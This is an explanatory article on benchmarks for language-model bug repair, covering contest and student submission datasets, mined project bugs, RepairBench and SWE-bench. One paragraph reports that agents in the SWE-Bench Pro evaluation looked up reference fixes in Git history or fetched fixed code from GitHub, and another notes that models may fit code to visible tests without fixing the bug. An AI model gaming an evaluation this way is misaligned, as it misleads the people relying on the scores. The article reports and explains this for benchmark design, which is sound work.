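# Benchmarks for evaluating language models at fixing program bugs: where the bugs come from, which languages they cover and what they ask of the model

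## What a bug-fixing benchmark contains

A bug-fixing benchmark is a collection of faulty programs with a way to check whether a proposed fix works. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare automatic repair tools, which are now mostly language models. The result is usually the percentage of programs that the model repaired. What that percentage means depends on where the benchmark's builders got the programs, what they let the model see, and what they accept as a repair.

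In everyday use, a bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its programmer did not want. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 151 datasets of software defects, defines bugs as unintentional errors that can make software behave unexpectedly or miss its requirements. "Unintentional" fits poorly here, because many benchmarks consist of bugs that somebody inserted on purpose. *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, 2015) emphasises behaviour instead, defining a bug as "undesired program behavior that a programmer would like to repair". For a benchmark, it is enough that the program ought to do one thing and does another.

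### A worked example

The Python function `largest` should return the biggest number in a non-empty list.

```python
1  def largest(numbers):
2      best = numbers[0]
3      for i in range(1, len(numbers) - 1):
4          if numbers[i] > best:
5              best = numbers[i]
6      return best
```

Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, and `range(1, k)` counts from 1 to k − 1. For a list of three numbers, the loop on line 3 should visit positions 1 and 2, which `range(1, 3)` produces. The programmer forgot that `range` already stops before its second argument and subtracted 1 from the length, so the loop never reaches the last number. Programmers call this an off-by-one error.

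The function often gives the right answer anyway. It returns 9 for the list [3, 9, 5], because the number it skips is not the biggest. For [3, 5, 9] it returns 5. A test is a piece of code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the required one:

```python
assert largest([3, 9, 5]) == 9    # passes
assert largest([3, 5, 9]) == 9    # fails: the function returns 5
```

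A patch is a record of a change to code, with a minus sign before each line to take out and a plus sign before each line to put in. This one repairs `largest`, and with it both tests pass:

```diff
-    for i in range(1, len(numbers) - 1):
+    for i in range(1, len(numbers)):
```

The builders of a benchmark can put four different questions to a model about this function.

| Question | Name of the task | Right answer for `largest` |
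|---|---|---|
| Is the program faulty? | bug recognition | Yes |
| What type of error does it contain? | bug identification | Off-by-one, or the nearest type on the benchmark's list |
| Which line contains the error? | bug localisation | Line 3 |
| What is the corrected code? | repair | Any code that always returns the biggest number |

A script can check answers to recognition, identification and localisation tasks against a stored label, because the answers are short. Repair has no single right answer. A model could delete the "- 1", loop over the numbers directly, or replace the loop with Python's built-in `max`, and any of these would work. In their review *Automated Program Repair*, Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024) note that any required behaviour can be implemented in infinitely many ways, so accepting only fixes that resemble the developer's is "extraordinarily strict". The obvious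 alternative is to run the repaired code.

The tasks also overlap, since a model that repairs `largest` has normally found the fault on line 3 first, unless it was told where to look. Renzullo and colleagues separate full repair, which includes finding the fault, from patch generation, where the tool only has to propose a change. Many of the tools they reviewed took the fault's location from the benchmark's record of the human fix, which makes the problem easier.

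### When a program counts as repaired

A formal definition comes from Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *DebugBench*, a benchmark of 4,253 bugs in short programs. Let R be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is an input the program must handle and y is the output it must return for that input. Write a(x) for what program a actually returns when it runs on x. Then:

- a is faulty if R contains at least one pair (x, y) for which a(x) ≠ y;
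- a corrected program a\* is a repair if a\*(x) = y for every pair (x, y) in R.

For `largest`, R contains infinitely many pairs, such as ([3, 9, 5], 9), ([3, 5, 9], 9) and ([4], 4). Failing a single pair proves that the program is faulty, but passing pairs proves the repair correct only if they cover all of R.

Nobody can run all of R. Even if `largest` only had to handle lists of exactly ten whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, there would be 2³²⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁹⁶. With large software, the worse problem is probably that nobody has written R down. The maintainers of a big library know roughly what it should do, and they decide unusual cases when a user complains.

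So benchmark builders use a finite test suite T, a small selection of pairs from R, and count a program as repaired if it returns y for every pair in T. Tian and colleagues used the test suites of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each bug has one to three known tests and 8 to 100 unknown ones.

An incorrect fix can pass every test in T. Suppose a model changes line 3 of `largest` to `for i in range(1, 3):`. Both of the tests above now pass, but the function still ignores the last number in a list of four, and it crashes on a list of two, which the original did not do. Repair researchers call a patch that passes all the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

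*Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair* (Ebrahim, 2026) compares tests with two other ways to judge a fix. Differential testing checks the repaired program against a trusted reference version, so any fix with the same behaviour can count. Property checking determines whether the output obeys a stated rule. For `largest`, the rule would be that the result is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it. Property checking can give a stronger guarantee, but only where somebody has written a suitable rule. Such rules are easy to write for a six-line function but rare for a web framework.

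### The parts of a bug instance

Each item in a benchmark is a bug instance, which contains the faulty code and, in most benchmarks, a reference fix (the known correct change, also called the gold patch) and tests. For `largest`, these are the six lines, the two-line patch and the two assertions. Many instances also include a problem statement, which describes what the program should do or what is going wrong.

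Builders can sort the tests into two kinds by running each one on the code before and after the reference fix. A fail-to-pass test, like the one with [3, 5, 9], fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is fixed. A regression test, like the one with [3, 9, 5], passes before the fix and must still pass after it. Without regression tests, a model could pass by making `largest` return the last number in the list, which is correct for [3, 5, 9] but wrong for [3, 9, 5].

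*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) gives an early example of the same problem. It describes a small C program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When the first number is 0, the program prints the right answer and then loops forever, so the failing test, which uses the inputs 0 and 55, has to require that the program stop as well as print 55. A variant that prints the second number and exits passes this test. A single regression test exposes the variant, because given 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. The correct patch adds one line that makes the program exit after printing.

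The amount of code that comes with the bug varies enormously. In a snippet-level benchmark, the model gets one function or short program. Tian and colleagues made their bugs from LeetCode solutions that average 468 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text. In a repository-level benchmark, the model gets a whole code project. The best-known of these, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), has 2,294 instances drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Leaving out test files, the average codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, and the average reference fix adds or removes 32.8 lines. Each instance has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the software still works.

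The problem statement in SWE-bench is a GitHub issue, a message that a user or developer posted on the project's public page. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 instances screened by human programmers, includes a short issue as an example of a good instance. A user of SymPy, an algebra library, reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text "(2\*x)/(x-1)" and pastes in the error message, which shows that the code read a variable before giving it a value. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that it returns the correct expression. The model receives the issue and the codebase but not the tests. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that a maintainer of the project would see the same information.

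Other benchmarks describe the bug through its tests. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) pairs the issue-based SWE-bench Verified with the test-based Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that supplies the faulty version, the fixed version and the tests that expose the failure. A model that can see a failing test has an exact symptom to work from, whereas a model given an issue must work out from prose what behaviour the user wanted. Jimenez and colleagues describe an issue as typically a bug report or a feature request, so a score on SWE-bench covers some work that is not strictly bug fixing.

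A benchmark also needs to include the environment in which its bugs occur, because a bug may appear only under particular conditions. For example, a bug caused by a number too large for a 32-bit machine to store may disappear on a 64-bit one. Le Goues and colleagues list what it takes to reproduce a bug: the exact version of the source code, the tests or specification, instructions for running the tests, the compiler and its version, and the operating system with its libraries. They therefore shipped their larger dataset with virtual machines, simulated computers on which the bugs were known to occur. SWE-bench Verified uses Docker containers, which serve the same purpose with less overhead.

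All this takes a lot of work, and some datasets leave it out. Renzullo and colleagues observe that collections big enough to train a model on tend to be essentially program text, without test suites or a working build. Users of these collections have to compare a repair with the reference fix as text, so a correct repair may be marked wrong because it is written differently.

### From search-based tools to language models

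Bug instances take this form because of tools older than language models. GenProg, which Weimer and colleagues presented in 2009, took as input a faulty program, some tests the program passed and a test it failed. It kept a population of variants of the program and made new ones by deleting, inserting and swapping statements, with the inserted statements copied from elsewhere in the same program. It ran each variant on the tests, favoured those that passed more of them, and stopped at the first that passed them all. It repaired ten C programs, 63,000 lines in total, in under 200 seconds each on average. GenProg didn't use bug reports, so the tests were its only source of information about what the program was meant to do.

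More such tools followed, but their makers mostly evaluated them on bugs they chose themselves, and direct comparisons were scarce. To change that, Le Goues and colleagues built ManyBugs, with 185 bugs from nine large open-source C programs, and IntroClass, with 998 bugs from students' homework. *Bears* (2019), a paper on a later Java benchmark, calls them the seminal benchmarks made for automatic repair. But researchers came to prefer Defects4J, which was designed for research on software testing. Renzullo and colleagues examined 118 repair papers from 2018 to 2023 and found data from Defects4J in 44 and from ManyBugs in five.

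The share of those papers that used machine learning rose from less than one in six in 2018 to more than three in four by 2023. The older datasets were poorly suited to testing these tools, because the public code used to train a model may already include the bugs and their fixes. They were also small. The earlier studies of language-model debugging that Tian and colleagues compare with their own used between 40 and 151 bugs. Datasets designed for language models soon followed, with SWE-bench in 2023 and DebugBench and MdEval in 2024. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists MdEval with 3,513 debugging tasks in 18 programming languages.

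In *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found 36 benchmarks for managing bugs among 291 released before June 2025: 5 for defect prediction (guessing which code is likely to contain bugs), 20 for localisation and 12 for repair. The groups overlap because Defects4J and SWE-bench are used for both localisation and repair. The repair benchmarks range in size from the 40 small programs of QuixBugs to a set of 172,700 samples of misused Java interfaces, for which researchers score fixes by text similarity.

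Ebrahim complains that the properties of most benchmarks depend on whatever bugs their builders happened to collect, when the builders could have chosen those properties. Five properties do most to shape a score. The source of the bugs (student and contest submissions, project histories, or deliberate insertion) affects how closely they resemble the bugs that working programmers meet, and how likely it is that a model has seen the fixes. The error categories determine whether results can be reported separately for different kinds of bug, such as missing brackets and faulty logic, or only as one total. The programming languages limit how far the results generalise, and Hu and colleagues find that benchmarks concentrate heavily on a few languages, above all Java. The task determines whether the model must recognise, name, locate or repair the bug, and how much help it gets. The scoring rule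 defines success, and the most common measure is pass@1, the share of bug instances that a model repairs with one attempt at each, as judged by the tests.

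## Bugs from student and contest submissions

A submission bug is a bug in a program that somebody handed in for grading. Websites that grade programs are the easiest place to find faulty ones in bulk. On a contest site such as Codeforces or AtCoder, users submit programs that try to solve a problem, and an automatic judge runs them on hidden tests. Many people fail a few times before they pass, and the site keeps every attempt. Some programming courses work the same way. A benchmark builder can pair a rejected program with the same person's later accepted program, which serves as the reference fix.

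### From two submissions to a bug instance

Prenner and Robbes (2023), in *RunBugRun*, describe the procedure step by step. They started from Project CodeNet, an IBM collection of more than 13 million submissions to AtCoder and a similar site, Aizu. Then they:

1. grouped the submissions by user and problem;
2. compared every rejected program in a group with every accepted one, and counted the tokens that differed;
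3. kept the pairs that differed by at most six tokens;
4. removed programs with syntax errors;
5. ran both programs on the tests, and kept the pair only if the rejected one failed a test, the accepted one passed them all, and neither ran out of time.

Tokens here are the units of a programming language, such as a name, a number or an operator. The fix for `largest` removes two tokens, the minus sign and the 1, so step 3 would keep that pair of programs.

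The tests took more work because CodeNet doesn't include the judges' hidden ones. The examples in the problem descriptions yielded 9,082 tests, about two per problem. CodeContests, a dataset that DeepMind used to train a contest-solving model, supplied another 331,834. For 111 problems that still had too few tests, Prenner and Robbes wrote scripts that generated random inputs, ran 10 to 15 accepted programs on each input, and stored the output as correct if every program gave the same one. Contest problems have many independent correct solutions to compare this way, but bugs in software projects normally don't.

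Other researchers pair incorrect and correct programs differently. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ConDefects*, start from a user's final accepted program and search the earlier attempts for ones that a single changed line would have corrected. The dataset in *Peer-aided Repairer* (2024), which comes from a university data structures course, pairs each correct program with the student's last incorrect attempt. That attempt is probably the closest to the correct program, while an early one may contain several mistakes.

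### What the judge's verdict supplies

A judge also reports how each program failed. Haque, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *FixEval*, call a user's series of attempts at a problem a submission path, and give the example of two wrong answers, then a program that was too slow, then an accepted one. Each verdict is a label that the benchmark builder gets for free. Khan, Bari and colleagues (2023), in *xCodeEval*, use five verdicts for faulty programs:

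| Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Compilation error | The program did not compile or start, because of a syntax error |
| Runtime error | It started and then crashed, for example by dividing by zero |
| Time limit exceeded | It needed more time than the problem allows |
| Memory limit exceeded | It needed more memory than the problem allows |
| Wrong answer | It ran to the end and printed the wrong output |

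The cause of a bug may be hard to guess from these symptoms. One Java program that Haque and colleagues reproduce multiplies two numbers and stores the product in a type too small for it. The judge reports a wrong answer, as it would for a bad formula, but the fix is to change `int` to `long`. The verdict also depends on the language. Another Java program they reproduce declares the variables `a` and `b` but then uses `A` and `B`, which causes a compilation error. The same mistake in Python causes a runtime error, because Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. This kind of error was the most common among the Python programs in RunBugRun that crashed, at 33%.

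The verdict gives some idea of how hard a bug is to fix. Haque and colleagues trained CodeT5, a small code model, to repair submissions. It fixed compilation errors most often, and fixed crashes and slow programs, which may need a change to the main algorithm, much less often. Adding the verdict to the model's input raised its pass@1 from 8.65% to 10.94% in Java and from 6.86% to 7.32% in Python. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are only of historical interest.

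Dataset builders use the website's verdicts on submissions to decide which ones to leave out, so two datasets from the same website can contain quite different bugs. FixEval keeps compilation errors and slow programs, RunBugRun drops both, and ConDefects includes only programs that gave wrong answers.

### The main datasets

IntroClass is the older of two datasets of beginners' C programs. Le Goues and colleagues recorded every attempt by about 200 students at six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers or counting the vowels in a word. The students could submit as often as they liked, and learned how many tests they had passed but not what the tests were. A program counts as buggy if it passes at least one test and fails at least one. Programs that fail every test are left out because they are typically too malformed to be worth repairing.

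IntroClass has two independent test suites for each assignment. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and the researchers built the other, mostly with an automatic tool, to exercise every branch of a reference solution. A researcher can give a repair tool one suite and use the other to check its fix. Each bug comes with the student's final program, but some of these programs still fail tests, so some bugs have no working reference fix.

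*DeepFix* (Gupta, Pal and colleagues, 2017) collected programs that do not compile, which IntroClass leaves out. They came from 93 tasks in an introductory course. In one program, a closing brace is missing on line 13, but the compiler reports the error on line 18. DeepFix has no tests, so a repair counts as successful if the program compiles. This is a weak check, because a tool could pass it by deleting the line named in the error message. The DeepFix repair tool therefore rejects any change that loses the names and keywords of the original line. It completely fixed 27% of the programs.

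Codeflaws, by Tan, Yi and colleagues (2017), consists of C programs from Codeforces. A typical bug is the condition `if(sum>=n)` where the program needs `if(sum>n)`. Each bug comes with a few tests for the repair tool and a larger held-out suite for checking the repair. The benchmark has 7,436 programs, including the corrected ones, and some later papers mistakenly give this as the number of bugs.

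FixEval and RunBugRun both draw on CodeNet but filter it differently. FixEval uses AtCoder's published tests and enforces each problem's time and memory limits, so a correct but slow repair fails. RunBugRun allows programs for the same problem in both its training and test sets, as long as different users wrote them. Prenner and Robbes chose this split because they thought unseen problems would be too hard for the repair tools of 2023. In xCodeEval, where repair is one of seven tasks, Khan and colleagues instead set aside 1,354 problems that appear nowhere in the training data.

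Wu and colleagues built ConDefects because older datasets might be in the training data of the models being tested. They took only AtCoder problems published from October 2021 on, after the training cut-off of the original ChatGPT, and let users select bugs by date. Newer models have later cut-offs, so they may have been trained on the bugs in the original collection, which ends in September 2023. DebugEval, a benchmark with several debugging tasks, also takes the bugs for its repair task from AtCoder.

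| Dataset | Source | Languages | Bugs | What decides a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntroClass | Introductory course | C | 998 | 95 tests across six assignments |
| DeepFix | Introductory course | C | 6,971 | The compiler |
| Codeflaws | Codeforces | C | 3,902 | On average 3 tests for the tool and 40 held out |
| FixEval | AtCoder, Aizu | Java, Python | About 245,000 and 1.1 million | About 25 tests per problem |
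| xCodeEval, repair part | Codeforces | 11 languages | 17,699 in the test set | About 50 tests per problem |
| RunBugRun | AtCoder, Aizu | C, C++, Java, Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go, PHP | About 450,000, with over 30,000 in the test set | Published examples, CodeContests tests and some generated ones |
| ConDefects | AtCoder | Java, Python | 1,254 and 1,625 | The tests for each problem |

### What submission bugs are like

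The programs are short, and each is a single file that depends only on the standard library, so a model never has to search a codebase. They average 36 lines in Codeflaws and 41 in the Python part of ConDefects. The Java programs in ConDefects average 181 lines and 16 functions, probably because contestants paste in ready-made code for reading input.

Each program also has a precise specification. A contest problem states the possible inputs and what the program must print for each, which at least implicitly defines the set R of required input-output pairs. GitHub issues are rarely this complete.

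Faults can be harder to locate in short programs than in long ones. A standard method ranks statements by how often failing tests run them compared with passing tests. Wu and colleagues tried this on 944 Java programs from ConDefects, and the faulty statement ranked first in 5.7% of them, compared with 14.7% of 306 bugs from the much larger programs in Defects4J. A likely reason is that nearly every test of a contest program runs nearly every line, so passing and failing tests run almost the same statements.

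The fixes in these benchmarks are small, mainly because the builders selected small ones. RunBugRun includes only bugs whose fixes change at most six tokens, and almost 30% need a change to just one. When Prenner and Robbes gave a version of CodeT5 five attempts at each bug, it repaired 68.7% of the one-token bugs but only 42.8% of the six-token ones, so the limit makes the benchmark easier than the submissions it came from. They set the limit because repair tools still struggled with larger changes, and suggested raising it once the tools improved.

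Many of these bugs come from the same student or are duplicates. A student who cannot find a mistake may submit almost the same program ten times. Le Goues and colleagues deliberately kept duplicates in IntroClass to reflect how often beginners make each mistake. Gupta and colleagues instead picked one faulty program at random per student and task. IntroClass covers only six assignments, so its 998 bugs provide much less evidence than 998 independent bugs would, and a tool that handles one common mistake could get credit for many of them.

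### Beginners' errors and contestants' errors

Beginners often make mistakes in the programming language itself. Gupta and colleagues list missing braces, stray symbols, incompatible operators and undeclared variables, and compare them to grammatical errors in ordinary writing. Such errors have little to do with the task the student was attempting, so repairing them mainly tests whether a model knows the rules of C, and there is now little doubt that models do.

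Beginners' buggy programs that compile mostly print the wrong output. In IntroClass, wrong output accounts for 8,469 of 8,884 failed tests, and crashes and endless loops account for the rest. Fixing these bugs takes some understanding of the task, but the tasks are so simple that even older models did well on comparable ones. In the student-assignment track of the first international program repair competition, a tool built on GPT-4 produced 434 patches for Python programs, of which 367 were correct, according to APR-Comp's *Competition Results*. Tests do not measure whether students can recognise their own programs in the corrected versions, which probably matters more to a tutor.

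Contestants usually know the language, and more of their errors lie in the algorithm, such as a wrong boundary, a number that grows too large, or a method that is too slow for the biggest inputs. Contest sites have beginners too, and the problems vary widely in difficulty. AtCoder marks problems from A (easiest) to E, and Haque and colleagues found that CodeT5 repaired fewer programs as the problems got harder. Repairing a program for a hard problem is better evidence of algorithmic skill, but not necessarily of debugging skill, since a model that can solve the problem can write a correct program without using the faulty one.

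### When the fix is a rewrite

Datasets that pair a user's failed submission with their later correct one treat the second program as a repair of the first, even though a contestant who realised that the whole approach was wrong may have started again.

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, filter out such pairs with a measure of similarity. If the later program keeps c lines of the earlier one, deletes d and adds a, then

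similarity = c / (c + d + a).

The reference fix for `largest` replaces one line out of six. It keeps five lines, deletes one and adds one, so the similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71. Suppose that the programmer had submitted this instead:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return max(numbers)
```

This version is also correct, but it keeps one line, deletes five and adds one, so its similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14. Stoica and colleagues keep a pair only if the similarity is at least 0.6, so they would accept the first version as a repair and discard the second.

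They applied the rule to about 3,000 submissions from seven Codeforces users, matching each failed attempt with the next program that passed. The cut-off removed about 900 submissions, more than the 567 pairs that remained after all their filters. Seven users are too few for a general estimate, but rewrites are evidently not rare. Haque and colleagues describe no limit on how much the two programs in a pair may differ, so FixEval presumably contains many rewrites.

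No threshold perfectly separates repairs from rewrites. A proportional threshold can exclude small repairs to short programs. For example, correcting one line of a three-line program gives a similarity of 2/4, which is below the cut-off. The fixed limits in RunBugRun and ConDefects avoid that problem but exclude every large repair. When a contestant replaces a slow algorithm with a fast one, the change is arguably both a repair and a rewrite.

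The mislabelling does little harm when tests decide whether a model has succeeded, because tests don't use the reference fix. It matters when researchers use the difference between the programs, for example, to mark the faulty lines, name the type of error, or train a model to make repairs. In the `max` pair, the difference marks all five lines of the function's body as faulty, but only line 3 is.

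### Models rewrite too

Stoica and colleagues also tested whether models repair programs or replace them. They gave three OpenAI models 356 of their bugs with three different prompts. One prompt contained only the problem and asked for a solution from scratch. Another added the faulty program and its verdict, and told the model to change as few lines as possible. The third was a more elaborate version of the repair prompt, which an automatic optimiser had tuned to reward correct programs that stayed close to the original. The table shows the share of correct programs, averaged over the bugs:

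| Model | From scratch | Simple repair prompt | Optimised repair prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 90% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 70% | 53% | 45% |

Every model did better writing a program from scratch than repairing the faulty one, even though the human fixes were all fairly small. The exception was GPT-5.1 on the bugs with the smallest human fixes, where it solved 95% with the simple repair prompt and 93% from scratch. Its repairs for those bugs still changed more than the human fixes did, and were on average only 0.83 times as similar to the faulty program.

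The comparison is somewhat unfair to repair. The repair prompts penalised every changed line and the other prompt did not, which may explain some of the gap. The models may also have seen solutions to these problems in training, which would help them most when they write from scratch. Still, a model can clearly score well on contest bugs without finding the bug if it is given the problem statement.

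A study of Codeflaws comes closer to isolating debugging. Farzandway and Ghassemi (2025), in *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models*, show prompts with the faulty code, test results and earlier attempts, but no description of the problem. The model has to work out what the program is for from the code and the tests. They ran three of Meta's Llama models on all 3,902 bugs, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, gave these results:

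| What the model received | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| The code alone | 29.01% |
| The code and test results | 36.80% |
| The same, plus a ranking of suspicious lines | 41.13% |
| Test results and repeated attempts, without the ranking | 42.92% |
| Test results, the ranking and repeated attempts | 44.93% |

The same model scores between 29% and 45% on the same bugs, depending on how much help it gets. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts came within the first four. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and current models would surely do better, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the percentages.

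Scores from the repeated-attempt versions can overstate how many bugs were fixed, because the model sees its test results and stops when every test passes. It may fit the program to those tests without fixing the bug, which is why Codeflaws supplies a held-out suite.

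## Bugs from software project histories

A mined bug is taken from a software project's history, along with the change that fixed it. Most projects use a version control system such as Git, which records each change, called a commit, with its date and a short message from the programmer. Anyone with a copy of this history can restore an earlier version of the code. When a commit fixes a bug, the version just before it is the faulty program, and the commit contains the reference fix.

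Mined bugs are closer than contest bugs to what programmers deal with at work. The project's own developers missed them, and somebody later thought them worth fixing. But they are much harder to turn into a benchmark. A contest program needs little more than a compiler, while a project from 2015 may need dozens of libraries in their 2015 versions, some of which may no longer be online.

### From a commit to a bug instance

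The builders of an executable benchmark, one that can run a proposed repair, have five jobs, though they don't always do them in this order:

1. find a commit that fixes a bug;
2. rebuild the project as it stood just before that commit;
3. run the tests on both versions, and confirm that there is at least one fail-to-pass test;
4. remove changes that have nothing to do with the bug;
5. freeze the environment, so that the bug still occurs years later.

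An obvious way to start is to search commit messages for words like "fix" and "bug", but this relies on programmers to write clear messages. For ManyBugs, Le Goues and colleagues looked for changes in test results instead. Write P(i) for the set of tests that version i of a program passes. They recorded a bug between version i and a later version j if

P(i) ⊊ P(j),

which means that version j passes every test that version i passes and at least one more. The extra tests are the fail-to-pass tests, and the tests in P(i) are the regression tests. The two versions also had to be as close together as possible, and the developers had to have changed only C source files between them. Le Goues and colleagues ran each project's newest tests on its old versions, so a test could expose a bug that was older than the test. In one of the bugs they found, PHP added 2 to a zero written in hexadecimal and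 got 4.

Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024), in *GitBug-Java*, give the clearest account of how many candidates each step eliminates. They started with 66,042 Java projects on GitHub and could run the tests of 1,363. From those projects, they kept commits made between January and October 2023 that fit one of two patterns. In the first, the developer changed the code and the tests together, and the new tests failed on the old code. In the second, a test was already failing, and a change to the code alone made it pass.

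| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Commits examined | 51,276 |
| Test results fit one of the two patterns | 508 |
| The fix changes source code, not only other files | 348 |
| The environment could be saved | 341 |
| Five runs without internet access gave identical results | 228 |
| Human reviewers accepted the change as a relevant bug fix | 199 |

The first drop is the largest but the least informative, since most commits never fixed a bug. The loss of 113 candidates in the offline runs is more concerning because they had already passed the basic test. Thirteen had technical failures. The other 100 either needed something from the internet or had flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. A flaky test can make a correct repair look wrong. Le Goues and colleagues guarded against this by running each test at least 100 times.

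The last row shows the step that removes unrelated changes. Of the 29 candidates the reviewers rejected, 15 only refactored code and 7 only added features. Silva and colleagues discarded whole commits. The Defects4J team went further and manually removed unrelated edits from each fix, so that the reference fix contains only the repair. This matters to anyone who uses the fix to identify the faulty lines.

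Older benchmarks most often went wrong in preserving the software environment each bug needs to run. Silva and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 26.6% to 96.9% of the bugs in existing benchmarks could still be reproduced, depending on the benchmark. They therefore saved a container with the complete environment for each bug, including all libraries, at an average of 412 MB. They still lost a few candidate bugs because a library became unavailable after they found the bug but before they saved its environment.

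Another problem with mined bugs is that the project's later history contains the fix. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files by themselves. Some agents used Git to look up the fix in the stored history or fetched the corrected code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to cheat.

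### What mining leaves out

A bug can only enter an executable benchmark if somebody noticed it, fixed it and had a test that detects it. Le Goues and colleagues had to leave some well-known programs out of ManyBugs. They couldn't script the test suites of Firefox and OpenOffice, the tests for the GCC compiler took more than an hour, and OpenSSL had no bugs that met their definition. They also left out race conditions, bugs that depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, because such bugs don't occur on every run. Benchmarks built this way therefore contain almost no race conditions, which can be among the most frustrating bugs to fix.

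The projects that get through can dominate a dataset, because once a builder has one project working, its history may yield dozens of bugs. PHP accounts for 104 of the 185 bugs in ManyBugs. GitBug-Java draws on 55 projects, but 81 of its 199 bugs come from one project, the GPS tracking system Traccar, and the median project contributes just one. A model that is unusually good at fixing Traccar's bugs would therefore score much higher on GitBug-Java than its general ability warrants.

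### Running a repair or comparing text

Defects4J is the best-known executable dataset of mined bugs. It started with 357 bugs from 5 Java projects and grew to 835 from 17. Silva and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most of these bugs were 10 to 15 years old, and that most needed a version of Java its maker no longer supported. BugsInPy, which Widyasari and colleagues released in 2020, follows the same design for Python.

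A dataset can be hundreds of times larger if its creators don't have to build and run the projects. Bugs2Fix, by Tufano and colleagues, contains short Java methods from before and after commits whose messages suggest a bug fix. Placeholders replace the names in the code, and a model succeeds if it produces the developer's version exactly. GitHub-Python, by Yasunaga and Liang, contains Python snippets with syntax errors but no human fixes. Researchers only check whether Python can parse the repaired snippet.

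| Dataset | Language | Size | What decides a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManyBugs | C | 185 bugs | Tests |
| Defects4J, version 2 | Java | 835 bugs | Tests |
| BugsInPy | Python | 493 bugs | Tests |
| GitBug-Java | Java | 199 bugs | Tests |
| Bugs2Fix | Java | About 124,000 pairs of methods | Identity with the developer's text |
| GitHub-Python | Python | About 38,000 faulty snippets | The Python parser |

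The larger datasets are useful for training, where a few mislabelled examples do little harm. They are poor for evaluation because comparing text can reject correct repairs, and because nobody has confirmed that each "fix" in Bugs2Fix fixed a bug.

*RepairBench* (Silva and Monperrus, 2024) scored the same patches both by running the tests and by checking whether each patch had the same syntactic structure as the developer's. In September 2024 the best model with complete results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the tests with 39.1% of its first patches, but only 11.7% matched the developer's structure. Requiring a match would have rejected more than two thirds of the patches that passed, although some of the passing patches were probably wrong, since tests miss things.

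### How RepairBench narrows the selection

RepairBench, a leaderboard for language models, uses only real bugs from real programs, each with a human fix and at least one failing test. The
 datasets also had to be reasonably easy to integrate. Only Defects4J and GitBug-Java met all the criteria.

RepairBench uses 484 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J and 90 of the 199 in GitBug-Java. It includes only bugs whose reference fix changes a single function, because the model receives one faulty function, along with the failing tests and the error message, and has to return a corrected version of that function.

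One of the bugs is in a Java library that reads tables stored as text. A function copies a row's values into a map, labelled by column name. The failing test gives it a row with only two values from a three-column table, and the function crashes when it looks for the third value. The prompt includes all of this, so the model doesn't have to find the function among hundreds of others or work out from a user's complaint that short rows are the problem.

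RepairBench tests models on 574 of 1,034 mined bugs, probably the easier ones, and gives them the location of each bug. The GitBug-Java search covered 51,276 commits, 90 of which became RepairBench problems. This filtering is defensible for comparing models, since they all get the same bugs, but the score is weak evidence of how often a model could fix the bugs programmers bring to it.

### SWE-bench and the GitHub issue

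SWE-bench gives the model only a GitHub issue and the whole project to work from. Jimenez and colleagues built it from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and, if they approve, merge into the code. A pull request often mentions the issue it resolves, with a phrase such as "fixes #24", so the benchmark can use the issue as the problem statement and the merged change as the reference fix.

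SWE-bench was built from 93,139 pull requests in 12 software projects. Of these, 11,407 were merged, resolved an issue and changed a test file. An environment was then built by hand for each release of each project, and the tests were run before and after every fix. This left 2,294 pull requests, about one in forty of the original set. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of them.

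Some candidates failed because the project would not install, and others because no test went from failing to passing. Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests use a function or class that the fix itself introduced. The issue usually doesn't mention the new name, and a model has no fair way to guess it. (Some such tasks got through anyway, as OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark in 2026.)

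To make a bug instance, they split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the hidden tests, and all other changes become the reference fix. Unlike the builders of Defects4J, they did not clean up the fix, so it may include edits that weren't needed to resolve the issue.

In 2023, the projects were far too long for models to read in full, so Jimenez and colleagues used a standard search method to pick files that shared words with the issue. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the selection included none of the files that needed editing in almost half the instances. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues with the selected files and only 4.8% when given the right ones, so the search was not the main obstacle. Today's agents search the project, open files and run code themselves.

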